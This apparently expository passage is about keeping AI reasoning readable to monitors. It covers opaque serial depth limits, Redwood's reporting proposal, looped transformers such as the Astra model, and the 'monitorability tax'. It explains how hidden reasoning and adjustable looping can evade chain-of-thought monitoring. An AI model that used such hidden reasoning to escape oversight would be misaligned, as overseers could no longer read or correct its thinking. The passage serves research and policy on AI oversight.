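It is also easy to turn a predictor into an agent. The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues played very strong chess when a short program chose the move with the highest predicted value. Someone could do the same with a Scientist AI by asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. Keeping the system non-agentic would therefore require controlling how people use it as well as how it is trained.

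### Limits on hidden depth

Designers can also limit how much a network can compute before it has to write something down. They can calculate a network's opaque serial depth, the length of its longest hidden chain of computation, before training and use it to decide which models to build.

In September 2026, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to do three things:

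- **Report depth.** Companies would publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across their most capable models, with outside verification. This would include research prototypes that have never been released, if they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.
- **Share evidence.** Companies would regularly publish what they know about how architecture and training affect the readability of a model's reasoning, and let outside experts check it.
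- **Publish a policy.** Companies would explain which architectures they consider risky and how they weigh performance against readable reasoning.

Redwood argues that verification wouldn't require companies to show outsiders their designs. Evaluators could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false claims to the evaluators.

A single depth figure is misleading for some architectures. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped transformer whose number of repeats can change when the model runs. A company could report a low depth and raise it later without training a new model. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's depth measure, raised this concern about GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* It is unclear how far developers would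 want to raise the number of repeats. According to an AI-written literature summary in the post, the largest published looped model repeats its layers only twice, although a much smaller one averaged 32 repeats.

Developers' public statements in 2026 set no binding limit. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had asked developers in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to consider how their decisions affect readable reasoning, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made a nonbinding recommendation in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps.

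OpenAI said it had limited the looping in Astra to keep the model's reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more details of the architecture (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*). Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October said they had been pushing for industry-wide commitments to keep AI reasoning readable (Understanding AI, *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*). OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns.

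A limit on depth also leaves room for short searches. Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the post on Astra, consulted experts on circuit complexity, who told him that such a limit has to be very low to be of much use. Graph search supports this, since eight layers are in principle enough to check for a goal 33 steps away. Hidden reasoning can also improve without any looping. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, found that models reason better without written steps when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes in architecture. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, notes that making a model larger has the same effect as looping. These findings support a suggestion in a reply to the forum question *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is hidden reasoning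 that people can't read) that commitments should cover both a model's architecture and tests of how readable its reasoning is.

### Keeping search where people can read it

A general objection to preventing search is that people want capable AI largely because it can solve new problems. Training can't store an answer to a problem nobody has solved, and good heuristics may not be enough to find one. A developer who removed search entirely would probably lose customers to competitors who kept it.

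One reply is that designers can allow search as long as they keep it in written reasoning or in ordinary code around the model. A model with limited hidden depth can still work through long problems in text, as in the star-graph experiments. This approach doesn't prevent mesa-optimizers, since a model that compares alternatives in writing can still be one. But it lets people see many of the alternatives the model considers, and sometimes its reasons for rejecting them.

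Readable search may require more computation. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. Inc. Russia reports that in earlier OpenAI research, a smaller model with long written reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model with short reasoning and was easier to monitor, but used more computation. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the overall burden on a developer of keeping reasoning readable the "monitorability tax". Even if everyone would benefit from readable reasoning, each company may fear that accepting this burden will put it behind its competitors. IAPS therefore discusses voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements.

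The forum post *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that giving a small model extensive reasoning training is unlikely to move its reasoning into text. It proposes varying how much computation the model uses and training it to put more of its reasoning into words where possible, but the results so far are only preliminary.

The reply also weakens as models improve, because a single forward pass may become enough for problems that once required written steps. The OpenAI study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. Astra may be an early example. In an independent test cited by Understanding AI, its odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model.
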